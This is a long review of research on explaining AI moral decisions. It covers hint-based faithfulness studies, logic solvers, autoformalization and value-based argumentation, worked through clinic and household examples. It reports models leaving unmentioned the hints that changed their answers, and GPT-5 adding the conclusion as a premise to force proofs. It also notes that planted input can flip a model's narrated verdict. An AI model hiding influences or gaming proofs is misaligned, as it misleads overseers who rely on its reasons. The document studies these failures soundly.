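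The method is still promising for a hospital or clinic that uses one system for many decisions. The hospital or clinic could store the premises behind each decision and have a solver check whether they are jointly consistent. A contradiction would show that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Asking the model to think longer may not adequately replace this check, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made moral verdicts only somewhat more stable.

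### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation may be valid, have true premises and rules that everyone accepts, and fit the system's other decisions, yet still have had no influence on the verdict. In Logic-Explainer, the model generates the proposed violation together with its first explanation, and the repairs come afterwards, so the resulting proof is a post-hoc explanation even if its steps are rigorous.

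One way to test a model's stated reasoning is to introduce an influence on its answer and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and had another model judge whether the first had acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

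Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. It varied with the kind of hint, from 79.4 per cent for hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, to 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinions and 35.5 per cent for the models' own supposed earlier answers.

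These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6 per cent overall. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Chen and colleagues had earlier found 39 per cent for that model and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to mention. In all the studies, models often left out something that changed their answer, but none supports a single figure for how often this happens.

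Models omit the hint more often in the final answer, which is the part users normally read. Reasoning models write a long working text before the answer, and many products hide or shorten that text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both parts for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent of cases the hint appeared in the working text but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent it appeared in neither. A user who saw only the answer would therefore have missed the hint's influence about two thirds of the time.

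The questions in these experiments were mostly academic, but the same thing could happen in the hospital. Suppose the feverish patient's notes mention that the head of department favours treatment, and the model recommends treatment because of this. It gives the patient's lack of competence as its reason, and the prover confirms the argument. The doctors would have a sound case for treating this patient, but the system might recommend the opposite for an identical patient on another ward, with an equally good proof.

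Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected over 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models. They sorted the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. They placed 86 per cent of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent for human adults. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. The researchers suspect that models have learned in training to use the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning.

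The evidence for this suspicion is weaker than the finding about language. Developers train models to talk about rights and dignity, and such talk largely defines Kohlberg's top stages, so high scores were likely whether or not the reasoning was genuine. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this possible circularity. The mismatch between reasons and choices is also hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons rather than their choices. People at any stage may argue for or against the theft in his best-known dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife. Reasons and choices were also strongly associated overall by the researchers' own measure.

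Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that pessimism about models' moral reasoning has gone too far. Earlier work had asked models for open-ended analyses of dilemmas and scored them against checklists written by philosophers. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write their own checklists. The checklists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had listed, while their open-ended analyses covered only 68 to 72 per cent. A model's failure to mention a consideration is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot recognise it.

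However, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, covered 86.2 per cent, about as much as the leading models, so the task may be too easy to tell good moral reasoners from poor ones. The ability to list the right considerations also does not show which of them affect a verdict, because a model that can think of nearly every relevant reason could easily find premises for whatever conclusion it has already reached.

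A model may also act against its own judgement of what is right. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gave several open models 248 scenarios twice, once as the agent who had to choose and once as an observer asked which option was right. Each scenario had a matching version without the pressure to do wrong. Under pressure, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes acted against their own judgement, while Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B showed no detectable gap. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. A proof that supports a model's judgement as an observer therefore does not show that the model would follow that judgement as an agent.

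Developers can close that last gap by letting the solver's conclusion determine the action, so that the hospital's system recommends treatment only if the solver can prove that treatment is obligatory. The proof is then a cause of the recommendation. The head of department's opinion could still influence whether the model describes the patient as competent, before the solver runs.

The hospital can test for this by rerunning the case with the opinion removed and then reversed, and comparing the premises that reach the solver each time. It can also ask the model for the best proof of the opposite verdict. If the prover accepts that proof too, the doctors should find where the premises of the two proofs differ and decide those points themselves.

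## Translating cases into logic and results back into words

In the hospital's system, a language model turns the feverish patient's notes and the hospital's rules into formulas, a theorem prover works only from the formulas, and a language model turns the result into a sentence for the doctors. Logic-LM, which Liangming Pan and colleagues published in 2023, has this structure, as do LINC and SatLM from the same year. Their evaluations measured how often the final answer was right, which doesn't show where a wrong answer came from.

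### Formalization, decision and narration

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call the three steps formalization, decision and narration. For yes-or-no questions they define when each is correct:

- Formalization is correct if the model's formula gets the same verdict as the formula the user intended.
- Decision is correct if the reported verdict is the true verdict for the model's formula.
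- Narration is correct if the conclusion the user reads matches the reported verdict.

Only the solver's decision comes with a certificate, a record that a separate program can check without trusting the solver or the model. If the solver reports that some statements can all be true together, the certificate can be an example in which they are. If it reports that they cannot, the certificate can be a step-by-step proof of this. The certificate applies only to the formula, so it remains valid even if the model mistranslated the case or misreported the verdict.

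Their definition of correct formalization is lenient. Suppose the clinic's policy is "staff may share a patient's record unless the patient objects", and the model translates it as "staff may share every record". For a patient who does not object, both versions give the same verdict, so the translation counts as correct. A trace that quotes the rule needs a stricter standard. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, require the formula to be logically equivalent to an acceptable reading of the sentence, so that the two agree in every possible case. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) defines a formalization as correct only relative to a stated criterion of equivalent meaning.

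### One rule with two translations

Suppose an insurer asks the clinic for the record of a patient who is unconscious. The model could translate the sharing policy in two ways:

- Literal: may share ⇔ ¬objects
- Protective: may share ⇔ (able to object ∧ ¬objects)

The patient has not objected and is not able to. Under the literal translation, the solver proves that staff may share the record, because he has not objected. Under the protective translation, it proves that they may not, because he is unable to object. Both proofs are correct, and a checker would certify both.

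Both translations are also defensible. The literal one follows the policy's wording, since objecting is an action and this patient has taken none. The protective one follows a plausible purpose of the policy, since a right to object does little for a patient who cannot use it. Many people would prefer the literal version if an emergency doctor asked about the patient's allergies. The two give the same verdict for every patient who is able to object, so the clinic could test either on thousands of ordinary cases without noticing the difference.

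The choice of solver can also change the result. If the notes don't mention an objection, a classical logic solver has no fact about objecting, so under the literal translation it can't prove anything about sharing. A logic program assumes there was no objection, as it did with harm, and permits the sharing.

### How often translations are wrong

In an early study that Huang and Deng cite, a strong model of its time translated only 38 of 150 randomly chosen statements perfectly. Much of the later work uses Lean, a theorem prover that first checks whether a formal text is well formed, or "compiles". *LeanReasoner* (2024) sent Lean's error messages back to the model for another attempt, but had no automatic way to check that a translation captured everything in the original.

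A logical translation can compile without capturing the meaning of the original. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives the example of a model that had to define a congruent number, a concept from number theory, and wrote only "True". If a model defined "consents" this way, the clinic could prove that every patient consents.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together, 87 to 99 per cent of its outputs compiled, but an output can compile even if the translation is wrong. The table illustrates some of the errors they list, using the clinic's policy.

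| Error | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Wrong direction | If staff may share the record, the patient does not object |
| Dropped condition | Staff may share every record |
| Invented premise | This patient has agreed, though nobody recorded it |
| Conclusion as premise | Staff may share this record |
| Contradiction | The patient objects, and the patient does not object |

Kim and colleagues looked for signs that models distort a translation to make a proof succeed. They found little evidence of this when a model did the whole task at once, since it usually reported failure instead. In another set-up, the model first wrote the formulas and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added premises anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it had added the conclusion itself as a premise.

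A program can detect added premises by comparing the two stages, but it can't detect a mistranslation at the start this way because it has nothing to compare. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. This interpretation appeared in its working text, but the model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge did not detect the error.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested translations of 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models both graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample, this test agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5 per cent of the time. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but only 57.7 per cent of the statements had one that passed.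 Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but failed were mistranslations.

Lean's error messages helped the agent but also caused many of these failures. A model that keeps rewriting a formula until it compiles can lose the original meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed. With Lean's messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76.

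Newer models do much better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94 and 96 per cent of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83 per cent for each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections, classifying only 4 as translation errors and attributing most of the rest to errors by the judge. Opus 5.5 was therefore reviewing some of its own translations. The review did not cover accepted translations, and both translators may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, frontier models now seem able to translate most statements of this kind correctly.

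This changes what a rejection means. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors:

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Here e is the share of translations that are wrong, m is the share of wrong ones that the judge misses, and f is the share of right ones that it rejects. If m and f are both 10 per cent and 30 per cent of translations are wrong, 79 per cent of rejections are real errors. If only 1 per cent of translations are wrong, 8 per cent of rejections are real errors. In that case, among 1,000 translations, the judge would catch 9 of the 10 wrong ones and reject 99 right ones. Staff who must read 108 warnings to find 9 errors may well stop reading them.

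The mathematical results do not carry over directly to moral rules. A textbook defines "continuous" exactly, but the clinic's policy does not define "objects". Everyday cases also depend on unstated facts, as He and Wang's science questions did.

### Sensitivity to wording

A reliable translator should give equivalent formulas for two sentences with the same meaning. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found that rewording a mathematical statement affected whether two models' translations compiled and how faithful they were. However, it measured faithfulness by how closely a formula's text matched a reference answer. Clark and Katz call such measures brittle because renaming or reordering parts of a correct formula lowers its score.

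*Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) tested seven models with controlled rewordings and traced most of the sensitivity to translations that failed to compile. The clinic would at least notice such a failure. People may also disagree about whether two wordings of a policy mean the same thing, a problem that mathematics mostly avoids. "Unless the patient objects" and "if the patient has no objection" look interchangeable, but a model might translate one literally and the other protectively. The clinic could translate several wordings and compare the verdicts for the unconscious patient.

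### Testing translations against each other

A solver can compare two translations by searching for a case in which they disagree. If no such case is possible, they are equivalent. For the literal and protective translations, the solver would return the case the clinic needs to discuss, in which a patient has not objected and is unable to.

Checking translations for equivalence works well for short rules that use the same vocabulary. In richer logics, the search for a proof may not finish. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations, their method proved 113 equivalent and left 70 unresolved. Agreement is also weak evidence if all the translations come from the same model. A model that always translates "unless" literally will produce ten equivalent formulas, and the clinic will never see the protective version.

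FOL-Proof avoids this by comparing the model's translation with formulas derived from a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. A program uses the grammar to list the possible readings of a sentence and turns each into a formula. It accepts the translation if a solver proves it equivalent to at least one of these formulas, rejects it if a complete search finds no match, and otherwise abstains.

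Translation into logic must allow for several readings of a sentence because, according to an audit that Clark and Katz cite, up to 48 per cent of sentences in collections of such translations have more than one legitimate reading. For instance, "A nurse must approve every release" could mean that one particular nurse must approve them all, or that each release needs approval from some nurse.

Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula. Half of the formulas contained one deliberate error. FOL-Proof judged every formula correctly. The best language-model judge accepted 98.8 per cent of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9 per cent of the wrong ones. The judges were small models, with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so current models would probably do better.

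The researchers also used FOL-Proof to filter problems, passing a problem to the solver only if every translated sentence in it had a certificate. On three standard problem sets, every answer the system gave was then correct, but it answered only 25.5, 56.7 and 70.2 per cent of the questions.

A certificate from FOL-Proof shows that the grammar permits a reading, but the writer may not have intended it. In five cases, FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P", which the grammar allows but people rarely mean. At the clinic, "some patient does not consent" could become "no patient consents". FOL-Proof would also probably reject the protective translation, since "able to object" does not appear in the policy. Checking a sentence against a grammar can reveal ambiguities in its structure but not those that arise from its purpose.

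The clinic could make better use of the list of readings by running the solver on each one. If the verdicts agree, the ambiguity doesn't matter for this patient. If they differ, the system should abstain and show them to a person.

### Translating back for a person to confirm

Another remedy is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original text. Language models are unreliable at this comparison alone, because the second translation can undo an error in the first. In one of Clark and Katz's tests, a model translated each formula into English and back, and a solver checked whether the new formula was equivalent to the starting one. This method accepted 90.3 per cent of correct formulas but rejected only 22.0 per cent of wrong ones.

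A person who knows the policy's purpose can do better, but translating the formula back into fluent English may hide the problem. The literal formula would naturally become "staff may share a patient's record unless the patient objects", which the clinic's manager would recognize as her own sentence and approve.

It is more useful to show her what the formula permits. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that does this for the rules governing who can use a company's cloud systems. It computes which requests a policy allows and describes them in readable form. In a user study, people reviewed changes to policies with 93 per cent accuracy on the hardest sub-task, compared with 39 per cent without the tool. For the clinic's literal formula, such a description could be a list of three cases:

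- Able to object, has not objected: share.
- Able to object, has objected: do not share.
- Unable to object: share.

The manager doesn't need to know any logic to question the last line.

### Limiting what the model may write

Developers can also restrict what goes into the formal record. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model propose facts only from a fixed vocabulary, which excludes anything the rules are supposed to derive. In the clinic case, the model could write "objects" or "able to object" but never "may share", so permission to share could come only from applying a rule. This would block GPT-5's most common kind of addition, writing the conclusion as a premise.

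The model can still write a false fact in the permitted vocabulary, such as that a heavily sedated patient is able to object. The system therefore translates each case twice and abstains if the two results differ. On some tasks, it also checks the facts behind an answer against the source text.

On 240 legal questions that needed two to four steps of inference, a model reasoning in words got 84.6 per cent right. Adding a solver without the checks raised this to 98.8 per cent. With the checks, which were a restricted vocabulary and two translations, the system answered 233 questions (97.1 per cent), all correctly. The gain in accuracy therefore came from the solver, and the checks held back doubtful answers. In these runs the model was only instructed to keep to the restricted vocabulary, but Li and colleagues later tested an enforced version on recorded outputs.

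The drawback of abstaining is clearer on a public set of questions about contracts. Per 1,000 questions, CPUNeSy with DeepSeek gave about 709 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and withheld 201. DeepSeek reasoning in words got about 799 right and 201 wrong. For a clinic with staff to handle the withheld fifth, 90 wrong answers would be much better than 201, but without such staff, patients would be left waiting whenever an answer was withheld.

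Two translations can also share a mistake. On the same contract questions, DeepSeek's two translations agreed on a wrong answer 252 times. Checking the translations against the source text removed 63 of these wrong answers, but also 51 correct ones. The check relied on a language model, which may misread a contract the same way the translator does.

A solver can help find a missing fact. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for a fact that would settle an undecided question, then uses the language model to check whether the text or common sense supports it. If the clinic uses the protective translation and the notes omit whether the patient was conscious, the solver would identify "able to object" as the missing fact. Whether the patient can object is a much narrower question than whether to share the record, and a nurse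 could answer it by looking at the patient.

With GPT-4o, this system scored 98 per cent on problems in simple, artificial English, compared with 90 per cent for Logic-LM. On problems with more natural sentences, it scored 75 per cent and Logic-LM scored 76.

When translated statements contradict each other, the system keeps the consistent set with the highest confidence. This would be risky at the clinic, because the system could discard a patient's objection if its translation into a formula had low confidence. A person should resolve contradictions about consent.

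### Putting the verdict into words

Solver output is easy to misread when narrating a result. To prove that staff may share a record, a solver often assumes that they may not and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it reports "unsatisfiable", which means that the assumption cannot hold and staff may share the record. Narrating "unsatisfiable" as "no" would reverse the answer.

Under ordinary conditions, four of the five small open models that Huang and Deng tested always reported the verdict correctly, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed 4 of 240. However, text planted in a model's input can make its final answer contradict a correct verdict.

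The remedy is to replace the model in this step with an ordinary program that looks up the verdict in a fixed table and prints the matching sentence. Huang and Deng prove that the conclusion is then correct if the formalization is correct and the verdict determines the answer. They add that a human reviewer's time is better spent checking the formalization than rechecking a certified verdict.

For moral questions, the table needs more than "yes" and "no". A solver's failure to prove that staff may share a record does not prove that sharing is forbidden. The rules may leave the matter open, or the solver may have run out of time. Each outcome needs its own sentence, because "the policy forbids this" and "the policy does not settle this" call for different actions.

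The reasons can also use fixed wording. If the clinic approves a sentence for each rule, the program can build the explanation from the sentences for the rules in the proof, such as "Staff may not share this record, because the patient is unable to object." This may read stiffly, so a language model could add a friendlier version underneath, as long as the reader can see which text came from the solver.

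### When proofs become cheap

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written from a company that verifies software, argues that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "formal verification" to mean many different things.

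Mathematicians have a partial answer for famous theorems, which is to check that the formal statement matches a trusted standard version. *ProofVMM* (2026) includes this check in its summary of criteria for accepting a machine-checked proof. The clinic's sharing policy has no standard version, so somebody with the authority to set the policy first has to decide what staff should do when a patient cannot object, and whether the same rule applies to emergency doctors and insurers.

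## Connecting explanations to the values people hold

The clinic still has to decide who may see an unconscious patient's record. Its sharing rule can't settle whether an emergency doctor and an insurer should get the same answer, but the purpose of the rule might. An explanation rests on a value when its trace continues past the rule to the good that the rule protects and to the people who care about that good. For the insurer's request, the trace could be:

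- The patient has not objected, but he is unable to.
- Staff may share a record only if the patient is able to object and has not done so.
- This rule protects patients' privacy.
- The clinic's patient council ranks privacy above an insurer's interest in pricing its policies accurately.
- Staff may not share the record.

Anyone who objects to the decision can dispute the facts and the rule, and can now also argue that the rule does little to protect privacy, that the ranking is wrong, or that the council does not speak for this patient.

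A value is a general good that people consider important. A norm is a rule for what people should do, such as the sharing rule, and people can break it. A goal is a result that somebody can reach and then stop pursuing, such as getting the record to the hospital by noon. A preference is one person's ranking of options. A patient's preference for letters over phone calls explains why the clinic writes to that patient, but gives the clinic no reason to write to anyone else.

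Researchers often blur these distinctions. *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon) uses "values" to cover subjective preferences in general, and mentions a taste for vanilla ice cream. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes values as moral "goals". A reader who finds a "value" in a trace should therefore check whether it is a good that other people have reason to respect or just something somebody wants.

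### Arguments that attack each other

Values usually enter a trace through arguments. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments together with a list of which arguments attack which. An attack means that the first argument, if accepted, counts against accepting the second. Suppose an emergency doctor asks for the unconscious patient's record:

- A: Share the record, because the doctor needs to know his allergies.
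- B: Do not share it, because he has not agreed.
- C: The record contains nothing about allergies.

A and B attack each other, and C attacks A. To find out which arguments to accept, a program uses these definitions:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another.
- It defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- It is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
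- It is complete if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.

The program first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, which here means C. It then rejects A, because C attacks it. B now has no remaining attackers, so the program accepts B as well. The grounded extension is {B, C}, so the clinic should not share the record.

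If the record does list allergies, C drops out. A and B then attack each other and no other argument resolves the conflict, so the grounded extension is empty. Both {A} and {B} are admissible, but the framework provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Letting an audience's values decide

Bench-Capon argues in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* that people often cannot prove each other wrong about what to do, so the role of argument is to persuade. Whether an argument persuades depends on what its audience cares about. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who can't afford both a new car and a holiday. The cost of the car is an argument against the holiday. Sarah can ignore this argument if she would rather travel, but it is decisive for Jeremy, who loves cars.

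Value-based argumentation assigns a value to each argument and a ranking of values to each audience. An attack then succeeds unless the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack:

x defeats y for an audience ⇔ x attacks y, and the audience does not rank val(y) above val(x)

Here val(x) is the value that argument x promotes. In the emergency, A promotes health and B promotes privacy. For an audience that ranks health higher, B's attack on A fails and A's attack on B succeeds, so the clinic should share the record.

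Argument C is about a fact. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign such arguments the value "truth", which every audience must rank first. Otherwise, a doctor who cared most about health could dismiss the fact that the record lists no allergies, which would be wishful thinking.

| Does the record list allergies? | Health ranked above privacy | Privacy ranked above health |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | share | do not share |
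| No | do not share | do not share |

An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does. When the record lists no allergies, B is objectively acceptable, so the clinic does not need to settle how much privacy matters. When the record lists allergies, A and B are each only subjectively acceptable, so the trace has to include the ranking.

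A single ranking of values can also explain why two requests get different answers. If the insurer's argument promotes commercial efficiency, an audience that ranks health first, privacy second and efficiency third will share the record with the doctor but not with the insurer.

A program can find the accepted arguments quickly when the ranking of values is fixed and no arguments for the same value attack each other in a circle. Checking every possible audience is harder, because ten values have more than 3.6 million strict rankings. Deciding whether at least one audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

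### A secret cigarette

Value-based argumentation uses values to settle conflicts between existing arguments. Values can also determine which reasons enter the discussion. *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, by Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, uses each person's values to filter the premises that person is willing to consider. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, by Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), adapts this filter to T. M. Scanlon's moral theory.

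Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would justify it. An objection to a principle must be personal, meaning it concerns the interests of someone affected; individual, meaning it concerns the principle's effect on one person rather than its total effect on a group; and generic, meaning anyone in the same position could raise it.

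In the worked example, a household robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and has to decide whether to tell that person's partner. Call the smoker Ana and the partner Ben. The example considers only privacy and autonomy, and each person gives the information a weight for each value:

| | Privacy | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 |

A reason enters the discussion only if its weight is at least 2, so Ben's privacy drops out. Four rules then connect the remaining reasons to the decision:

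1. If information belongs to someone who would not be the one receiving it, that person has a privacy concern.
2. If they also find the information sensitive enough, this is a reason not to disclose it.
3. If they have consented to disclosure, rule 2 does not apply.
4. If the information matters enough to the receiver's autonomy, this is a reason to disclose it.

The information belongs to Ana, Ben would receive it, and Ana has not consented. Rules 1 and 2 therefore give Ana an argument of weight 3 against telling Ben. Rule 4 gives Ben an argument of weight 2 for being told, since knowing would help him make better-informed choices. Ana's autonomy also passed the filter, but it supports no argument because rule 4 applies only to receivers. Ana's argument is stronger, so it defeats Ben's and the robot keeps the secret.

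The framework compares reasons in pairs and never adds them up. If two other housemates also had reasons of weight 2 to know about the cigarette, their reasons and Ben's would total 6, but Ana's reason of weight 3 would still prevail because it outweighs each of theirs. Scanlon rules out adding because a principle must be justifiable to each person separately, and no single person bears the total. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues describe a car that must either run over a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint. The pedestrian's objection is far stronger than the owner's, and on this view no number of owners with scratched cars could outweigh it.

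They also use this case against the method of Wallner and colleagues, which builds a separate framework for each person and accepts only the arguments that everyone accepts. The pedestrian and the owner might have no accepted argument in common, so that method might support neither action.

Comparing reasons one at a time is less convincing when they are equally strong. If a rescue robot can save either one drowning person or five others, and all six have equally strong claims to be saved, every argument defeats every opposing one and the grounded extension doesn't determine whom to save. Many people think the robot should save the five. A designer who agrees would have to add a rule that breaks ties by the number of people saved.

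The robot could tell Ana, "I did not tell Ben, because the information is yours and you had not agreed to share it. Your privacy mattered more here than helping him make his own choices." Ben is harder to answer, because a full explanation would reveal the cigarette. Even "I can't tell you" would reveal that there is something to hide if the robot said it only in such cases. The robot could instead tell him in advance that, as a general principle, it does not share sensitive information about one member of the household with another without consent. Because Scanlon's reasons are generic, the robot can justify this principle to Ben without mentioning Ana.

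Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the result by misreporting their weights. If Ben gave his autonomy a 4, the robot would tell him. They expect that, in practice, designers would usually assign the weights or a system would infer them from context. The explanation would then rest on somebody's estimate of what Ana and Ben value, and the trace should record whose estimate it was. The framework also includes only the values it is given. If Ben had asthma, the robot would not account for it until a designer added health as a value.

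### Several stakeholders

In the cigarette example, all the reasons come from the two people affected. The Jiminy advisor also counts institutions as stakeholders. Each stakeholder supplies its own set of norms, and the program builds arguments from all of them.

In the version from 2018, a smart home detects signs of marijuana in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The program builds five arguments:

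| Source | Argument | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | This is bad behaviour, so alert us, and then do not alert the police | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| Law | This is illegal behaviour, so alert the police | health, legality |
| Manufacturer | Do right by customers, so do not report them unless the law requires it | good to consumers, privacy |
| Teenager | If the use is medical, it does not count as illegal | none |
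| Sensors | The use is recreational | none |

The sensors' argument defeats the teenager's. Two sets of arguments then remain, both of which include the sensors' argument. One adds the law's argument, and the other adds the parents' and the manufacturer's. The program chooses between them using a ranking of values that puts legality first and health last.

It also needs a way to compare sets of values, and the researchers discuss two. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second, the first contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything on the parents' side, so the home calls the police. Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if the second contains some value that nothing in the first ranks below. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so they tie. Whether a child gets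 a police record could therefore depend on a technical choice that few parents would know about.

The paper's sample explanation for calling the police gives the norms and the choice of principle, then states that the program rejected the parents' argument because it accepted the law's. But these two arguments attack each other, so the same sentence with the names swapped would justify the opposite decision. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* favors argumentation as an aid to explanation partly because it conveys a notion of causality. Here the ranking caused the decision, so the explanation should start with the ranking and name whoever set it.

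Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, no longer assume a fixed ranking of values or stakeholders, because people may never agree on one. The revised program tries three methods in order:

1. It checks whether the stakeholders' arguments, taken together, already resolve the conflict.
2. It combines the norms themselves, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders.
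3. If the conflict remains, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in this context.

Their example of a smart speaker shows what the second method adds. Under one of the manufacturer's norms, being registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally. Under one of the law's norms, anyone doing so must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation. It takes both norms to produce an argument that the manufacturer must comply. This argument attacks another of the manufacturer's own norms, which requires the speaker to collect data without permission if it detects a critical danger.

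### Weighing the facts instead

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) treats ethical principles as assumptions that an argument can attack. It assigns weights only to facts and does not rank values. In its example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. The risk of harm without the medicine has a weight of 7 out of 10, and the refusal has a weight of 9.

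The weight of an attack is the smallest weight among the facts behind it, which is 7 in both directions. If the user tolerates no conflict, the system finds two consistent positions: act for the patient's good and give the medicine, or respect her autonomy and withhold it. If the user chooses to ignore attacks of weight 7, the system adds a third position, which keeps both principles but supports both actions. It reports a weight of 7 for giving the medicine and 9 for withholding it. The researchers interpret this as a slight recommendation to withhold it, which a person can override.

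This system usefully presents the choice to a person along with the drawbacks of each option. However, the weights still compare autonomy with well-being, because the 9 measures how firmly the patient refuses and the 7 measures how much danger she is in. The example treats her reduced mental capacity only as something that raises the risk, so her refusal keeps its full weight however confused she is. In the case of the feverish patient, incapacity undercut the refusal itself.

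The four approaches differ in what settles a conflict:

| Approach | What settles a conflict | When it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based argumentation | The audience's ranking of values | Opposing arguments promote the same value |
| Contractualist framework | The strongest single reason | The strongest opposing reasons are equal |
| Jiminy advisor (2023) | The combined norms, then rules on whose norms take precedence | The precedence rules do not cover the case |
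| Weighted assumption-based argumentation | A person, using the weights | It leaves the final choice open by design |

### Where rankings come from

The simplest source of a ranking is an expert or an authority. In 2018, Liao and colleagues expected that certification bodies would supply rankings when they approved a system for sale, and that users could set their own when little was at stake. Designers can also start from psychologists' lists, such as Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values or moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt helped to develop. These lists name values but do not determine how a particular household or clinic should rank them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that general lists often suit a particular problem badly, so researchers commonly choose values for each problem.

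A program can also infer a ranking from what people do. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score every course of action on each value and combine the scores:

A(τ) = w₁A₁(τ) + w₂A₂(τ) + … + wₘAₘ(τ)

Here τ is a course of action, such as a route through a city, A₁(τ) is how well it serves the first value, and w₁ is how much the person cares about that value. The program learns in two steps. First, a neural network learns each value's scores from pairs of routes that experts have compared. The experts' answer for a pair is a number between 0 and 1:

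y = e^A₁(τ) / (e^A₁(τ) + e^A₁(τ′))

An answer of 0.5 means that both routes serve the value equally well. Second, the program observes the person's choices and adjusts the weights until an agent with those weights would make the same choices.

In the paper's small example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway even though it is slower. The researchers warn that such weights depend on the units. If the efficiency scores were in hours, converting them to minutes would change the totals to −218 for the city and −253.2 for the motorway, and the same weights would favour the city.

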